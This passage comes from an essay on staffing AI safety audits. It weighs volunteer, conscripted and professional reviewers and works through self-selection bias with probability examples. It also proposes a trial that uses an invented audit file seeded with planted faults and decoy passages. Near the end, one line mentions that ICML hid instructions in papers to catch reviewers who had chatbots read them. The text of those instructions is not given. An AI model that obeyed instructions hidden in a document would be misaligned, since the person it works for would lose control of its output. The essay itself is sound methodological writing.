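Oi and the Gates Commission also paid attention to turnover. Draftees served for two years and mostly left, so the army was always training replacements. Volunteers tend to stay longer, which leaves more experienced soldiers and fewer people tied up in teaching or learning. In the audit scheme, each reviewer trains for one week and works for four. That adds up to

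240 × 4 = 960 weeks of work a year,

which 21 permanent staff could do if each spent 46 weeks a year on audits. At $400,000 each they would cost $8.4 million. A government that looked only at its own budget would choose the $300,000 scheme, even though it costs society more.

The comparison with soldiers is a little unfair to drawn reviewers. An army has to teach most recruits their trade, while a security engineer already has most of the necessary skill and mainly has to learn one company's systems. But technical testing depends heavily on knowing those systems, so short service would do the most harm there. It would do less harm to a week-long check of whether a finished report supports its conclusions.

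### Who accepts an invitation

Drawing names at random doesn't produce a random group if most people refuse. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) note that typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited to an assembly are willing to take part, and that these volunteers differ from the rest of the population. They designed a lottery that fills quotas for characteristics such as age and education while making the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow.

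Quotas can correct only for characteristics that organisers record. Suppose 10% of the public are very worried about AI, and 12% of them accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. The worried people's share of the volunteers is then

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 31%,

three times their share of the population. If they are spread evenly across ages and levels of education, a panel that matches the census perfectly on both will still have this bias. People who love AI could be over-represented in the same way.

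Compulsion would remove most of it. Even if the law excused 40% of everyone else for work or family reasons and only 10% of the worried, because few of them asked, the worried would make up

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%

of the panel. Generous exemptions would let more of the bias back in. Compulsion also puts people in the room who would rather be elsewhere, and nothing in the lottery can make them listen. An organiser could try higher pay, childcare and shorter sessions first, and see how much acceptance rises.

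How much self-selection matters depends on the job. A panel judging how much risk is acceptable bases its claim to speak for the public on resembling the public, so a 3% acceptance rate is a serious weakness. For technical testing, it hardly matters that the testers are enthusiasts, as long as they find the faults and someone else judges how serious those faults are. Experts drawn from a voluntary list are a middle case. The Italian accountants selected in the draw mostly accepted, but they had asked to be on the list.

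### A trial with the same planted faults

An organiser could compare these reviewers by giving them the same audit file. The file should describe an invented developer, so no company has to expose its secrets to hundreds of people. It might contain six technical faults, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model, and six faults of reasoning, such as a conclusion about all users based on tests of beginners alone. It should also contain a dozen passages that look suspicious but are sound, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get full marks.

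Four groups of 60 would examine it:

- specialists hired from evaluators and audit firms;
- experts drawn at random from a conference's list of authors, who receive a paid invitation and may refuse;
- experts drawn from the same list, who must take part as their reviewing duty for the year;
- members of the public drawn at random and paid to attend.

Using a conference would avoid the need for a new law, since authors who submit papers already owe it reviews. ICML has set a precedent for experimenting on reviewers. According to its *LLM Policy*, it used random assignment in 2026 partly to compare outcomes under its two sets of rules on AI.

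Everyone would have the same training and the same week to work. They would first search the file alone and then discuss it in panels of 12, so the organiser could see whether discussion recovers faults that only one member had noticed or buries them. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the gap between two groups is

25 × √(2/60) ≈ 4.6 points.

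A 10-point gap in the share of faults found would therefore be just over two standard errors, large enough to take seriously. Five panels per group would be too few to learn much about the panels themselves.

The most useful comparison is between drawn experts who are compelled to review and drawn experts who accept a paid invitation. If the compelled experts do worse, they may be making less effort, or the people who refused the invitation may have been weaker reviewers. Conference records could help separate these explanations. CVPR planned to share data on each reviewer's assessments and lateness with the organisers of later conferences. With similar data, whoever runs the comparison could check whether the people who refused had been better or worse reviewers in the past than those who accepted. Hidden instructions like ICML's would catch some reviewers who had a chatbot read the file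 for them.

The organiser can't plant a right answer about how much risk is acceptable, but could still test whether reviewers judge it sensibly. After the search, each reviewer would read a short case and say whether the developer should release its model. Some, chosen at random, would read that the chance of a catastrophe was ten times higher, and some would see a different company's name. The reviewers' answers should change with the size of the risk but not with the company's name.
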